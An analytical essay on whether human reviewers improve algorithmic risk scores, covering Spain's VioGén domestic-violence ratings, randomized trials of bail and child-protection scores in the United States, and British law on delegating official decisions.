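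*The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022), by Eticas, a Spanish group that audits algorithms, describes how the developers built version 4.0 of the form. They followed 3,907 women who had reported violence in late 2015 and measured how strongly each indicator correlated with new assaults. Experts then doubled the weights of twelve indicators they considered critical for homicide, and gave a thirteenth, mental disorder in the aggressor, a flat three points. The developers set the thresholds to miss few repeat assaults, but also to keep the number of women at each level in line with the resources available to protect them.

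| Level | Points in version 4.0 | Share of active cases, 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Negligible | up to 9.4 | 45.3% |
| Low | 9.4 to 21.9 | 41.8% |
| Medium | 21.9 to 34.7 | 12.0% |
| High | 34.7 to 45.3 | 0.8% |
| Extreme | above 45.3 | 0.02% |

Women at the higher levels may get patrols near their homes, and the police may track the man's movements. Women at the lower levels mostly get follow-up calls.

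An officer who disagrees with the level can raise it but cannot lower it. Raising it creates work, because the state secretariat for security's current order, *Instrucción 1/2025* (Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad, 2025), requires the police to carry out every protective measure attached to a level. If a station lacks the people to do so, the officer must tell a superior and record the problem. Accepting a low score has no such consequences. The extra work probably discourages overrides in Spain, while Allegheny County discourages them by requiring a written argument. A police commander in Seville said that about 20 new cases arrive there every day, according to a 2024 New York Times investigation carried by The Star.

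Judges and prosecutors receive the first assessment along with the officer's answers, so they could notice a rating that looks too low. They receive later reassessments only if the risk level has gone up. Judges may treat the rating as evidence instead of checking it. In 2016 Stefany González Escarraman went to the police near Seville after her husband had punched and choked her, and VioGén rated her risk as negligible. The judge refused her a restraining order, citing that rating and the husband's clean record. He killed her about a month later.

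### Where the 95 percent comes from

Accounts of VioGén usually include the claim that officers accept its rating about 95 percent of the time. The Star attributes this figure to officials, and ABC News in Australia repeats it. Eticas cites a 2014 work by Zurita Bayona for it, and AlgorithmWatch also refers to a study from that year. The figure therefore seems to describe what officers did in 2014 or earlier, before the developers had collected the data for version 4.0. The officials who spoke to The New York Times may have had a newer count, but the article doesn't include one.

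Eticas also restates the figure in one place as 95 percent of *officers* leaving the score alone, which is a different claim. If officers keep the score in 95 percent of cases, every officer might change one score in twenty, or a few might change many while the rest change none.

A current agreement rate would not be comparable with the old one, because the software has changed. In 2019 the ministry added a second calculation that estimates the risk of homicide. When that risk is high, the software automatically raises a negligible or low rating to medium or high, so it now makes some of the corrections that an alert officer might have made.

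### The 98 killings

The ministry would not disclose the ratings of the 247 women whose partners or former partners had killed them after a VioGén assessment. The New York Times instead reviewed reports that a Spanish judicial body had issued between 2010 and 2022 and found ratings for 98 women who were later killed. VioGén had rated 55 of them as negligible or low risk.

This result is alarming, but it doesn't show that the ratings are worthless, because most women get a negligible or low rating. Those two levels covered 87 percent of active cases in 2021, but only 56 percent of the killings in the count. If the 2021 shares held throughout, killings were about five times as frequent among women with higher ratings. This estimate is rough because the shares varied from year to year, and because the women with higher ratings also had more protection, which presumably prevented some deaths.

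The ministry objected that some of the killings came more than a year after the first assessment and that in others the killer was a different partner. Martínez Garay (2025), who coordinated the University of Valencia study *Tres sistemas de policía predictiva en España*, also urges caution with the criticism. Homicide is so rare, at about 0.03 percent of reported victims by the ministry's figures, that any method of predicting it will raise a great many false alarms.

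In 55 cases, an officer could have raised the risk level but left it at low or below. The count doesn't show how many of those officers had reason to raise it. In January 2022, Lobna Hemid's husband beat her with a piece of a broken shoe rack. VioGén rated her risk as low, the police accepted the rating, and he killed her seven weeks later. A police report noted that she was tired during questioning and wanted to go home. Her neighbors, who had heard her screams, told reporters that nobody had interviewed them. If the officer made a mistake, it may have happened before there was a score to review.

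Daily experience also gives officers little reason to doubt a low risk rating. Martínez Garay recalculates the results of a 2016 study of 407 cases, in which VioGén rated the risk to 211 women as negligible. Three of those women reported a new offense within three months. An officer who accepted all 211 ratings would have seen no sign of a mistake in 208 cases.

### What the current version changed

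According to *The new protocol adapts the operating procedure* (Spain's Ministry of Territorial Policy, 2025), the new VioGén-2 platform has been running since October 2024, and new rules for using it took effect in July 2025. The main change to the ratings is that the "negligible" level no longer exists. The Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad explains that the word did not fit cases in which serious assaults followed. All women formerly rated "negligible" now count as low risk. The police reassess a low-risk case within 60 days if a court order is in force and within 90 days if not.

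Officers can now revise the first assessment for up to 72 hours, until they send their report to the court, so they have time to replace "don't know" answers with facts. The order describes the officer as making the final decision, whether or not they agree with the software, but officers can still only raise the level, even when they think it is too high. The order also specifies that the system doesn't use machine learning and that its thresholds don't change as cases accumulate.

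Dropping a misleading label is sensible, but it makes future counts harder to interpret. Madrid's regional government has called for a review of the rating protocols because three of the last four women killed in the region had a low rating. If the 2021 shares still held, nearly nine in ten cases would now be rated low, so three out of four is about what a rating unrelated to the actual risk would produce. Four cases are also too few to show much about how well the rating works.

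### Deciding before seeing the score

Ujué Agudo, a Spanish researcher who studies AI's influence on human decisions, told The New York Times that people should state their own decision before they see the software's. Douglas County does roughly this. A team reads the family's history and the new report, discusses them and reaches a view before opening the score. Like Allegheny's, the score runs from 1 to 20 and predicts whether a child will be removed from home.

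The scores hardly mattered. When a score matched the team's view, someone remarked that it sounded about right and the team moved on. Wildeman and colleagues found no instance of anyone questioning such a score. Middle scores, such as 8 or 12, annoyed the caseworkers because they had to either investigate or not. "That's a very neutral number for me," one said of a 12. The screen also showed the percentage of children with each score whom the authorities later removed, which was below 5 percent for scores under 9 and 35 percent for a score of 20. A team could have used these figures to set a threshold above which it would always investigate, but nobody discussed them.

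Caseworkers paid the most attention to scores they disagreed with, mainly to explain why the tool was wrong. They said it gave too much weight to a family's past. One team turned away a report with a score of 19 because the county had already investigated the earlier concerns. Caseworkers also suspected that particular facts, such as a parent's drinking, raised the score too much, and pointed out that the tool had no information about the current allegations or about help the family was already getting.

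Some of these objections were sound. The tool did ignore the content of the new report. But the caseworkers had little technical training, and some admitted that they hadn't read the material they were given. They also tended to assume that parents' criminal records raised the score, when the model didn't use those records. Misunderstanding what goes into a score makes it hard to discount it correctly.

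A high score changed the decision in only two cases. In one, the team had turned away an allegation of physical abuse, but after seeing a score of 16 they looked again at some unexplained cuts. In the other, a score of 20 made a caseworker uneasy about turning away an allegation of sexual abuse, and the team passed the new concerns to the colleagues already dealing with the child.

The researchers also tested whether higher scores went along with more investigations and found no statistically significant association. But the estimate is so imprecise that a ten-point higher score could reduce the odds of an investigation by more than half or raise them by more than three quarters. The study covers one county soon after the tool was introduced, and the caseworkers knew about the cameras.

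Douglas County and Spain differ in too many ways to attribute the contrast to the order of the steps alone. A team decides in Colorado, while in Spain a single officer often decides and the rating stands unless someone changes it. Still, the comparison suggests a trade-off. People who decide before seeing the score are more likely to keep an independent opinion, but they may then treat the score as something to dispute, and the county gets little benefit for its money.

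### Deference, distrust and stereotypes

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a system's output despite good reasons to doubt it. Psychologists attribute it partly to a belief that machines know better and partly to a reluctance to do demanding mental work when an answer is already on the screen. Researchers have observed it in experiments on aviation and health care for decades. A reassuring score can have the same effect as a wrong instruction, since an officer who sees a risk rated "low" may stop looking for danger.

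Experiments have also found the opposite reaction, in which people who watch an algorithm make a mistake often lose confidence in it faster than in a human who makes the same mistake. The Douglas County caseworkers don't fit either description very well. They used the tool without deferring to it, and mostly kept its result when it agreed with them.

A related pattern is selective adherence, or following advice when it fits a stereotype and discounting it when it doesn't. Public administration scholars Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested for this and for automation bias in three experiments in the Netherlands. Participants received a prediction and evidence that contradicted it. Some learned that the prediction came from an algorithm, and others that it came from a human expert.

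Participants did not follow the algorithm significantly more often than they followed the human expert. This is evidence against a special deference to machines, but people might still defer too much to both. In the second experiment, participants followed advice more readily when it matched a stereotype about a group, whether it came from the algorithm or the expert. This pattern did not appear in the third experiment, which was conducted with civil servants shortly after a scandal over childcare benefits in which Dutch authorities had relied on a discriminatory algorithm. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suspect the scandal had made officials more careful. They also warn that automation bias could grow as officials get used to working with these systems, which a single session cannot test.

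Selective adherence would be hard to spot from an agency's overall acceptance rate. Officers who accept 90 percent of a tool's ratings might accept nearly all the high ratings for one ethnic group and far fewer for another, so their decisions would be biased even if the tool was not. An agency could detect this by comparing how often officers raise or lower the tool's ratings for each group.

### Steering the result through the form

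Reviewers can influence a score without overriding it. In Spain, the officer who reviews the score has usually also supplied the answers used to calculate it. Two police officers told Martínez Garay's team that nearly every item on the form requires their own judgment, however carefully the manual defines it, and that their prejudices inevitably affect that judgment. The study gives the example of a woman who agrees to sex without protest because earlier refusals led to ferocious shouting and insults. Officers might differ on whether to record this as forced sex.

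Farías Pereira (2024), in *The relevance of the data collection process in the VioGén system*, argues that stereotypes about genuine victims can shape what officers record. Her argument is theoretical, and she doesn't measure how often this happens. Martínez Garay's team found signs, in incomplete data, that women born outside Spain get less effective protection. These signs are not enough to tell whether the cause is the answers, the weights, or something that happens after the rating.

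A single answer can change the risk level. Under version 4.0, a woman with 20 points was rated low risk. If the officer also marked the man as having a mental disorder, the three extra points brought her to 23, which was medium. An officer could raise the level this way without an override, or lower it by leaving an item unmarked, although the rules forbid lowering it openly. In either case, the record would show that the officer agreed with the system. Some staff in Poland and Allegheny County altered what they entered, but no source reports how often, if at all, officers in Spain do this.

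Victims also influence the answers. A woman whom The New York Times called Luz received low ratings after repeated attacks because she was ashamed and afraid to tell the whole story to police officers, some of whom she knew. Her rating rose to extreme only after a specialist lawyer helped her. An officer who carefully reviewed her earlier scores would have found that they matched the answers on the form.

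### What can a 95 percent agreement rate show?

Reviewers may keep a program's rating because they defer to it, or because they would have chosen the same one anyway. A low correction rate is therefore not enough to prove either that the program works or that reviewers have handed over their judgment. The Polish government drew the first conclusion from its caseworkers' very low correction rate, and critics of VioGén draw the second from a similar rate among officers.

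The rule that officers can only raise a level inflates the 95 percent figure further, if it already applied when the figure was measured. If officers' opinions were unrelated to the software's ratings, but they used the levels in the same proportions as in 2021, their opinions would match the ratings in about 39 percent of cases, be higher in 30 percent and lower in 30 percent. They could change a rating only when their opinion was higher, so the records would show about 70 percent agreement.

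To tell deference from real agreement, we need to know what officers would decide without the score. Eticas reports that researchers consider an ordinary control group impossible for VioGén, for legal, ethical and social reasons, since it would mean withholding the system from some women. It might be acceptable to have a randomly chosen group of officers write down their own rating after the interview but before they open the form, and then protect each woman at the higher of the two levels. If the officers' first ratings matched the software's in about 95 percent of cases, officers would mostly be accepting ratings they already agreed with. If the first ratings matched in only 60 percent, while officers outside the group still accepted 95 percent of the software's ratings, much of that acceptance would be deference.

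## Does human review make the decisions better?

That experiment would show how often Spanish officers defer to VioGén, but not whether the officers' own ratings are better than the software's. Comparing the two requires knowing what would have happened to the same people under a different decision, which is usually unknown.

### The outcomes that nobody sees

When a judge jails a man before his trial because he seems likely to commit another crime, nobody can find out whether he would have committed one. Court records therefore reveal a judge's mistake only when someone is released and commits a crime. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, in which a decision determines which outcomes anyone can observe.

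If released, people in jail might have behaved differently from released people with the same age and criminal history, so the released group's behavior can't reliably fill the gap. A judge may have jailed someone because of something that isn't in the file, such as a threat in the courtroom, that also helps predict how that person would have behaved.

One way to estimate what jailed defendants would have done if released is to compare lenient and strict judges. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, a review of research on risk assessment in criminal courts, describe how Kleinberg and colleagues did this with data from a place where cases go to judges at random. Lenient judges there release some people whom strict judges would have jailed, and the behavior of those people gives a rough estimate of what the strict judges' detainees would have done.

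Another way is to choose at random whether the judge sees a risk score in each case. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) shows that such a trial measures how much the score changes the number of mistakes, even though the total number stays unknown. The example below uses made-up numbers, with 1,000 cases in each group.

| | Judge doesn't see the score | Judge sees the score |
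|---|---|---|
| Released, no new crime | 600 | 620 |
| Released, new crime | 150 | 130 |
| Cash bail required | 250 | 250 |

With the score, the judge makes 20 fewer mistaken releases. Needless bail decisions can't be observed, but because people were assigned to the groups at random, each group should contain about the same number, $H$, of people who would commit no crime if released. The judge needlessly required bail from $H-600$ of them without the score and from $H-620$ with it, so the score also prevented 20 needless bail decisions, whatever $H$ is.

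A trial like this measures whether a score improves a person's decisions. Anyone who relies on human review as a safeguard also needs to know whether those decisions are better than decisions based on the score alone. To measure that directly, a court would have to decide some cases using only the score, which is rarely legal. Ben-Michael and colleagues instead use the trial's data to work out the best and worst results that the score alone could have produced.

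### One judge and a risk score

Dane County, Wisconsin, tested the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) in a trial from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. The PSA uses nine facts about a person's age and criminal history to rate the risk that they will miss a court date, commit a new crime or commit a violent one. A formula then turns the ratings into a recommendation. At a first hearing after an arrest, a judicial officer in the county either releases the person on a signature bond, which costs nothing, or requires cash bail. The officer received the PSA in a random half of the cases.

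In a 2024 preprint, Ben-Michael and colleagues analyzed interim data on 1,891 first arrests, all of which came before the same judge. The figures below are from that preprint and are given in percent of cases.

| | Recommendation hidden | Recommendation shown |
|---|---|---|
| Both chose a signature bond | 54.1 | 57.3 |
| Both chose cash bail | 15.8 | 18.2 |
| Only the tool chose cash bail | 20.7 | 17.1 |
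| Only the judge chose cash bail | 9.4 | 7.4 |
| **Agreement** | **69.9** | **75.5** |

An agreement rate of 75.5 percent might look like deference, but the judge agreed with the recommendation in 69.9 percent of cases without seeing it. On balance, showing it removed less than a fifth of the disagreement. (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that judges who saw the recommendation followed it 70 percent of the time, but that seems to be the figure for the cases where it was hidden.)

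The judge's decisions did not become more accurate. A decision counts as accurate if the judge required bail from someone who would otherwise have committed a new crime, or released someone who would not have. Neither kind of mistake became significantly more or less common, and the estimates are fairly precise. The judge also did not seem to know when to depart from the tool.

The tool alone would have been harsher than the judge. It recommended cash bail in about 36 percent of cases, while the judge required it in about 25 percent, and following it would have led to significantly more needless bail. For violent crime, according to the preprint, the tool would also have made more mistakes in total. For new crimes of any kind, the judge was clearly better if a needless bail decision is at least 1.78 times as bad as a release that leads to a crime. Below that ratio, the results are inconclusive.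 The researchers tried ratios from one hundredth to one hundred, and the tool was not clearly better at any of them.

Ben-Michael and colleagues also gave the nine facts to Llama 3, an open language model, which was also harsher than the judge. This result is limited evidence of what AI can do now, because Llama 3 is weak by the standards of late 2026 and wasn't given what the judge heard at the hearing.

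Results from a single judge are weak evidence about judges in general. Seeing scores in half the cases may also change how the judge thinks about the other half, which would make the score's effect look too small. The analysis assumes that this did not happen. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) uses the Dane County cases to simulate how judges' responses could bias the measured effect.

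### Did the bail decision matter?

The final results also show little benefit. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) reports that the tool moved decisions modestly toward its recommendations. Among people who scored 5 out of 6 for the risk of a new crime, 45 percent received a signature bond when the tool was available and 58 percent when it was not. Cash bail of $500 or less accounted for most of the difference. But 28 percent of people in the group with the tool committed a new crime, compared with 27 percent in the other group. The groups also did not differ significantly in violent crime, missed court dates, days in jail or measures of racial fairness.

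Griffin and colleagues offer two tentative explanations. The tool may not have separated people well, since those with high scores missed court only modestly more often than those with low scores. Cash bail may also have very little effect. They estimate that only about 5 percent of people would misbehave after a signature bond but not after having to pay. Out of 1,000 people with a score of 5, the tool moved about 130 from signature bonds to cash bail. If cash bail deterred 5 percent of those 130, the change prevented six or seven incidents.

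If bail hardly affects behavior, the number of new crimes would be about the same no matter whom officers chose for it, so that number can't show whether they chose the right people. The interim analysis also counts needless bail, which makes it useful here. But it treats bail as correct for everyone who would commit a crime after a signature bond, even those who would pay the bail and commit the crime anyway.

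*Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) deals with this by classifying people by what they would do under each decision. Some would not offend with or without bail, some would offend either way, some would offend only without bail, and some would offend only with it. A risk score cannot distinguish people whom bail would stop from those who would offend either way, because both groups would offend if released without bail.

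They apply this idea to a second trial of the PSA, with 9,855 first arrests in four Utah counties, where judges decide from paper files without a hearing or arguments from lawyers. The tool, which was harsher than the judge in Wisconsin, was far more lenient than these judges. Without the score, they required cash bail in 52.7 percent of cases even though the tool recommended release, and with the score they did so in 46.1 percent. Whether the score improved the Utah decisions depends on values, since the decisions made with it look better the more harm one thinks cash bail does in itself.

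### A trial in child protection

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) found a clearer benefit. The trial ran in a large Colorado county from November 2020 to March 2022 and covered 4,681 children. Teams of about five social workers met each weekday morning to decide which reports of abuse and neglect to investigate. Teams could open a score from 1 to 20, like Allegheny's, for a randomly selected half of households. Households reported again stayed in their original group. Teams didn't have to use the score, but they wrote it down in at least 73 percent of the cases where they could see it.

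Vaithianathan's team also built this tool and helped run the trial. But Grimon and Mills measured harm with hospital data from across the state, so the results don't depend on the team's records of success or the county's decisions about removal.

Children in the group without the score averaged 0.166 hospital admissions for injuries. Access to the score lowered this by 0.034, or 21 percent. The estimate narrowly misses the usual standard of statistical significance ($p = 0.068$), and its 95 percent confidence interval runs from a fall of about 43 percent to a rise of about 2 percent. An index that combines six kinds of worrying hospital visits fell by 0.05 standard deviations ($p = 0.046$). Far fewer children ended up in the worst 1 percent on that index, although the researchers had not planned that comparison.

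For 11 percent of the children in the score group, workers tried to open the score but couldn't because of a temporary technical failure. Those children did about as well as children in the group without the score, as one would expect if seeing the score made the difference. The trial found no clear change in new reports or removals, but it was too small to detect even fairly large changes in removals.

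An earlier version of the paper estimated a 29 percent fall in injury admissions. That figure lies well within the current confidence interval, so the revision changes the evidence less than it might seem to. Grimon and Mills explain a different revision, to an earlier finding that access to the score made workers somewhat less inclined to investigate high-scoring families. This odd result came from 544 children, now excluded, whose reports went to overflow groups that never opened the tool. Excluding them probably doesn't explain the smaller injury figure, since dropping children whom the score could not have helped should make the average effect larger. They also withdraw a claim that the score significantly reduced disparities between groups of children, because a statistical command handled the comparison incorrectly. The current estimates still point to smaller disparities, but they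 are too imprecise to rule out chance.

### How the teams used the score without copying it

Teams investigated about 30 percent of reports with or without the tool, and they were hardly more likely to investigate high-scoring families than low-scoring ones. Investigating more of the high-scoring families therefore does not explain these results.

Teams with access to the score did choose different families. Households were assigned at random, so both groups faced the same danger on average at the start. The best evidence is that children turned away by teams with the score later suffered less harm than those turned away by teams without it, by 0.06 standard deviations. This difference is only marginally significant, but the investigators' records are consistent with it. Investigators, who did not see the score themselves, found injuries on about 11 percent of the children they visited when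 the team had the score, compared with 6 percent when it did not.

Grimon and Mills think the score summarized a family's past and let the team concentrate on the present. The model used the family's history with child welfare but not the new allegation, which the team heard in full before opening the score. Workers were trained on two ways the score could mislead them. A child with no history gets a low score even if someone clearly alleges sexual abuse, which state law requires the county to investigate. A child with a long history gets a high score, but the county should not investigate if the new report doesn't describe abuse or neglect. Another visit to a high-scoring child may also achieve little, since the county had already investigated 30 percent of the highest-scoring children within the previous year.

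The teams' notes give this account some support. With access to the score, teams were 4.3 percentage points more likely to use words about time, such as "new" or "prior", and 4.1 points more likely to mention siblings or custody. Nearly all the reduction in harm came from difficult cases, such as those that teams discussed for at least 15 minutes or expressed uncertainty about in their notes. Any reminder to think about family history might have had some of the same effect.

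In the recordings from Douglas County, a high score changed only two decisions, but the scores may have had effects other than reversing decisions. An observer who looked only for reversals in Grimon and Mills's trial might also have concluded that the scores had little effect.

### Would the score have done better alone?

Grimon and Mills estimated what would have happened if the county had investigated only the 30 percent of children with the highest scores. They assumed that children whom workers had investigated, but whom this rule would have passed over, would not have been harmed by missing the visit, which favors the rule. For children whom the rule would have investigated but workers did not, they tried a range of values for the benefit of the extra visit.

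Under realistic assumptions, the teams with the score did better than the rule, but not by a statistically significant margin. The paper concludes that people and the algorithm together outperformed either one alone. The evidence is fairly good for the comparison with people alone but weaker for the comparison with the algorithm alone. Following the rule would also have meant investigating more Hispanic and low-income families than the workers did, without a greater reduction in harm to their children.

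A milder change would be to investigate every child with a score of 20, much as Allegheny's software presets an investigation for high scores. When teams worked without the tool, the highest-scoring children they turned away later suffered harm almost 0.6 standard deviations above average, so a mandatory rule might have caught some serious cases. The figure was only 0.1 when teams had the tool, so they had already found most of the children such a rule would have caught.

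*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* reports a different pattern from a trial in Northampton County, where supervisors received a score for some of 4,752 referrals over 14 months. Access to the score led to more services and foster-care placements for the children at highest predicted risk, with little change for the others. It also led to fewer later reports of maltreatment. So a score can apparently also help when staff adjust their decisions toward it. However, foster care could by itself reduce later reports, because the child no longer lives with the family that people had been reporting.

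### When the reviewer knows something the model doesn't

The Colorado trial suggests that review is useful when the reviewer has relevant information that the model lacks and enough time to use it. The Dane County results fit this fairly well. The judge there held a hearing, while the tool had nine facts, and the judge imposed less needless bail than the tool would have. By the same logic, the score had little to add for the judge, because most of those nine facts concerned a criminal history that the judge presumably already knew. Utah is a less clear test because its judges read the arresting officer's sworn account, which the tool did not use, but had no hearing in which to question it.

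A software fault in Allegheny County allowed a more direct test of whether reviewers notice mistakes. For a time, the screening tool displayed wrong scores for some reports, and *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* compared these with the correct scores. Screeners were less likely to follow the tool's recommendation when the displayed score was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override the recommendation. They could hear the caller and look up the family's records, so they presumably noticed when a score didn't fit the case.

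That is encouraging, but screeners who are less likely to follow a wrong score may still follow some. These errors were also relatively easy to catch, because they made the score disagree with facts that a screener could check. If the target label is badly chosen, every score is wrong in the same direction, so none looks unusual.

Laboratory experiments on human review generally give participants only the kind of recorded facts that an algorithm uses. In a study by Green and Chen that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi review, people who received an algorithm's advice predicted crime more accurately than people who did not, but still much less accurately than the algorithm. A reviewer with no extra information has little basis for overriding the algorithm except a different opinion about the same facts, which the algorithm usually weighs better.

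### Overrides that make things worse

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, found that judges usually didn't improve bail decisions by overriding an algorithm's recommendations, even though they knew things the algorithm didn't. When they overrode it, 90 percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and most did no better than if they had picked the cases to override at random. The other 10 percent did better than the algorithm in both accuracy and fairness.

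Angelova and colleagues collected case-file details that the algorithm had not used, such as homelessness, an out-of-state address and aggravating circumstances, to see what set the better judges apart. They then trained a model to predict each group's decisions. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the extra details made the better judges' decisions easier to predict, but not the weaker judges' decisions. The better judges were less likely to release people whose cases involved aggravating circumstances or a violent charge against an adult. The weaker judges were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which does little to predict misconduct. They also reacted more strongly to striking events.

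The sample had only 62 judges, so the better group was about six people. The explanation of what they did well is therefore suggestive at best. The finding that most overrides did not help is firmer, and it rules out the simplest version of the condition. Most of these judges had extra information, but many apparently used the wrong parts of it.

Kleinberg and colleagues found a similar weakness in how judges use information that an algorithm does have. The judges released people with a predicted risk of 75 percent nearly as often as people with a risk of 48 percent. They were too lenient toward high-risk people whose current charge was minor, and too harsh toward low-risk people whose current charge was serious. In a simulation, letting an algorithm decide whom to release could have cut crime, which here mainly meant missed court dates, by up to 24.7 percent, or jailing by up to 41.9 percent.

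The selective labels problem may help explain why judges don't correct these habits. A judge who jails people from out of state never finds out whether they would have returned for trial, and so can't learn from experience that the habit is a mistake. But the judge will probably hear about it if someone they released commits a terrible crime. Bail judges therefore learn much more about their mistaken releases than about their mistaken detentions, and years on the bench won't necessarily improve their overrides.

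The weaker judges' habits also raise the possibility that overrides add bias to a system. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report on a study by Stevenson and Doleac of sentencing in Virginia, where judges could depart from an algorithm's advice. Judges tended to give young, married or employed people more lenient sentences than the advice implied, and Black people longer ones. Stevenson and Doleac also found that the algorithm's influence declined over time. This is some evidence against the fear that judges come to depend on such tools, but it is also a concern if judges are increasingly ignoring good advice.

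Dyevre and Shahvaroughi reviewed the research on courts and concluded that risk tools have had "at most modest effects" on pretrial and sentencing decisions. One meta-analysis in their review combined 22 studies and found somewhat fewer incarcerations and slightly less reoffending where courts used the tools, but more than half of those studies had a serious risk of bias. The review found little sign that judges rely on the tools too much.

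### Can reviewers tell when a system discriminates?

Legislators often expect human reviewers to protect people from unfair systems as well as inaccurate ones. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested this in an online experiment with 1,411 professionals from human resources and banking in Italy and Germany. The participants chose whom to hire or lend to, with advice from a system programmed to be either fair or discriminatory. They were equally likely to follow either kind of advice, and their oversight did not prevent discrimination. The fair system reduced gender bias in their choices, but their own prejudices still influenced them.

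Like the clinicians who saw sepsis alerts one patient at a time, they could hardly have spotted the pattern from single cases. Suppose a system rejects 50 percent of male applicants and 60 percent of equally qualified women. Any one of those rejections could be reasonable. A reviewer would have to compare nearly 400 men with nearly 400 women to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference with an ordinary statistical test. A manager who fills a few posts a year will never see that many, but an auditor with the system's records could do the comparison in an afternoon.

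Better information might not have been enough, though. In interviews afterward, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness. A reviewer who notices a bias also has to care about it and see correcting it as part of the job. The experiment used simulated hiring and lending decisions, so participants might behave differently at work, where a rejected applicant can sue.

The doctors in Obermeyer and colleagues' study presumably wanted to help the sickest patients, yet they corrected little of the algorithm's bias. Each doctor could have noticed that a particular patient was sicker than their score indicated, but not the pattern across patients. Knowing a case mainly helps a reviewer correct that case, and only if something prompts the reviewer to look.

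### Should the model know less?

A reviewer's advantage depends partly on what the builders leave out of the model. The Colorado model did not include the new allegation, partly because the text of incoming reports did not reach the state's servers and partly because the county wanted a narrow model. Grimon and Mills think leaving it out may have helped, because it gave workers a clear reason to keep using their own judgment. They cite a research review by Vaccaro and colleagues, which suggests that people and algorithms work better together when the people are better at the task and know what their strengths are.

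Builders can now remove much of the reviewer's advantage by using a language model, which could read the whole report of a call, or an officer's sworn account of an arrest, in seconds. The resulting score might be much more accurate, but the reviewer would have less to add and might find it harder to say what their own contribution should be.

None of these trials tested such a system. The PSA is a simple point score, and the Colorado tool is a weighted sum like Allegheny's. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found only one advanced machine-learning system in use for predicting crime, at Pennsylvania's parole board. The evidence that people can improve on a score therefore comes almost entirely from scores that left out most of what those people had read or heard.

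## May a public body lawfully hand a decision to a learning system?

The law may require a reviewer even if the reviewer doesn't improve the decision, because it can matter who decides as well as how well they do it. When a legislature gives a power to a particular office, the officeholder usually may not pass it on without authority to do so. Lawyers call this rule *delegatus non potest delegare*, "a delegate cannot delegate". In *Algorithmic Decision-Making, Delegation and the Modern Machinery of Government*, Butler (2025) traces it to respect for Parliament's choice of decision-maker and to the public's need to know who is responsible.

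A statute may explicitly authorize delegation. Courts also infer this authority where the officeholder could not do all the work alone, and they do so so readily that in Britain the exceptions to the rule against delegation now matter more than the rule.

### Officials who act as the minister

The main British exception comes from *Carltona Ltd v Commissioners of Works*. An assistant secretary had signed a wartime order to requisition property, using a power that belonged to the minister. The Court of Appeal upheld the order in 1943 because ministers' functions are "so multifarious that no minister could ever personally attend to them". Under the Carltona principle, an official who decides in the minister's name acts as the minister's alter ego, so the decision is legally the minister's own and the minister answers to Parliament for it.

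Courts later applied the Carltona principle to agencies that run much of their own business, such as the Highways Agency, whose staff set speed restrictions on motorways. Courts leave the choice of official to the minister unless it is irrational. But a minister cannot use Carltona to hand a power to an independent officeholder. In *Bourgass*, the UK Supreme Court held that prison governors could not approve a prisoner's segregation beyond 72 hours on the minister's behalf, because the minister's approval was meant to protect the prisoner from the governor's decision. It is also seriously doubtful whether Carltona covers private contractors.

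Ministers answer for their officials, but a learning system is not an official, and private companies often build such systems. Lord Sales, a British judge who has written about the subject outside court, thinks we should not assume that the rules for human delegates apply equally to "delegation" to an automated system.

### Why the British rule misses most of the chain

Butler argues that the rule against delegation has become permissive and does little to ensure that officials make the important choices about a learning system. One reason is that courts concentrate on the final decision. *New College London* concerned colleges that sponsor foreign students and issue them a confirmation of acceptance, which counts heavily in the visa application. The Supreme Court rejected the argument that this gave the colleges the Home Secretary's power to admit people, because immigration officers "retain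 the last word" and refused a significant number of students who had the confirmation.

By the same reasoning, an official who reads a risk score and then decides has kept the power, even if a vendor chose the label, the training data and the threshold. Butler describes a case in which the Home Office made the final decisions, but this protected people very little. After a television report on cheating in an English test for visa applicants, the test's provider used voice recognition to look for people who had sat the test for someone else. The check flagged 97 percent of 58,000 results, an implausibly high share, and the Home Office relied on its findings to withdraw thousands of visas.

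The focus on the final decision can also make the rule too strict. Suppose a minister personally chooses what a system predicts, how heavily to weigh each kind of mistake and where to set the threshold, and the system then decides without a reviewer. That minister has controlled far more of the outcome than a minister whose staff approve a vendor's scores, but only the first needs legal authority to delegate.

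Officials break the law if they treat somebody else's recommendation as conclusive. In *Lavender*, the housing minister had a policy of refusing permission for certain mineral workings whenever the agriculture minister objected, and the court held that he had prevented himself from using his own discretion, which lawyers call fettering. *Rethinking Administrative Law for Algorithmic Decision Making* describes a range of rulings on how firmly an authority may stick to a policy. The orthodox position is that officials must not "close their ears" to other considerations, but courts have sometimes allowed them to apply a policy fairly automatically. A family that accused a county of rubber-stamping scores would therefore have a legal argument, though a high rate of agreement with the scores would not be enough to prove the accusation.

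Courts also tend to treat a power as something an officeholder may delegate entirely or not at all. Because nobody could personally decide thousands of cases, courts conclude that Parliament meant the officeholder to delegate. The officeholder may then delegate both the routine work and the few policy choices that one person could easily have made.

*Noon v Matthews* is an exception. The Conservators of the River Cam, the public body that manages the river at Cambridge, had let their river manager prosecute people who operated punts unlawfully. The High Court held that the Conservators had to set the prosecution policy themselves but could leave individual prosecutions to the manager. If courts applied the same rule to learning systems, the head of an agency would have to choose the target label and the threshold, and software might then lawfully apply them case by case. Butler thinks this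 division suits software well. A senior official cannot check every decision that a large staff makes in a day, but can make the few design choices that affect all of them.

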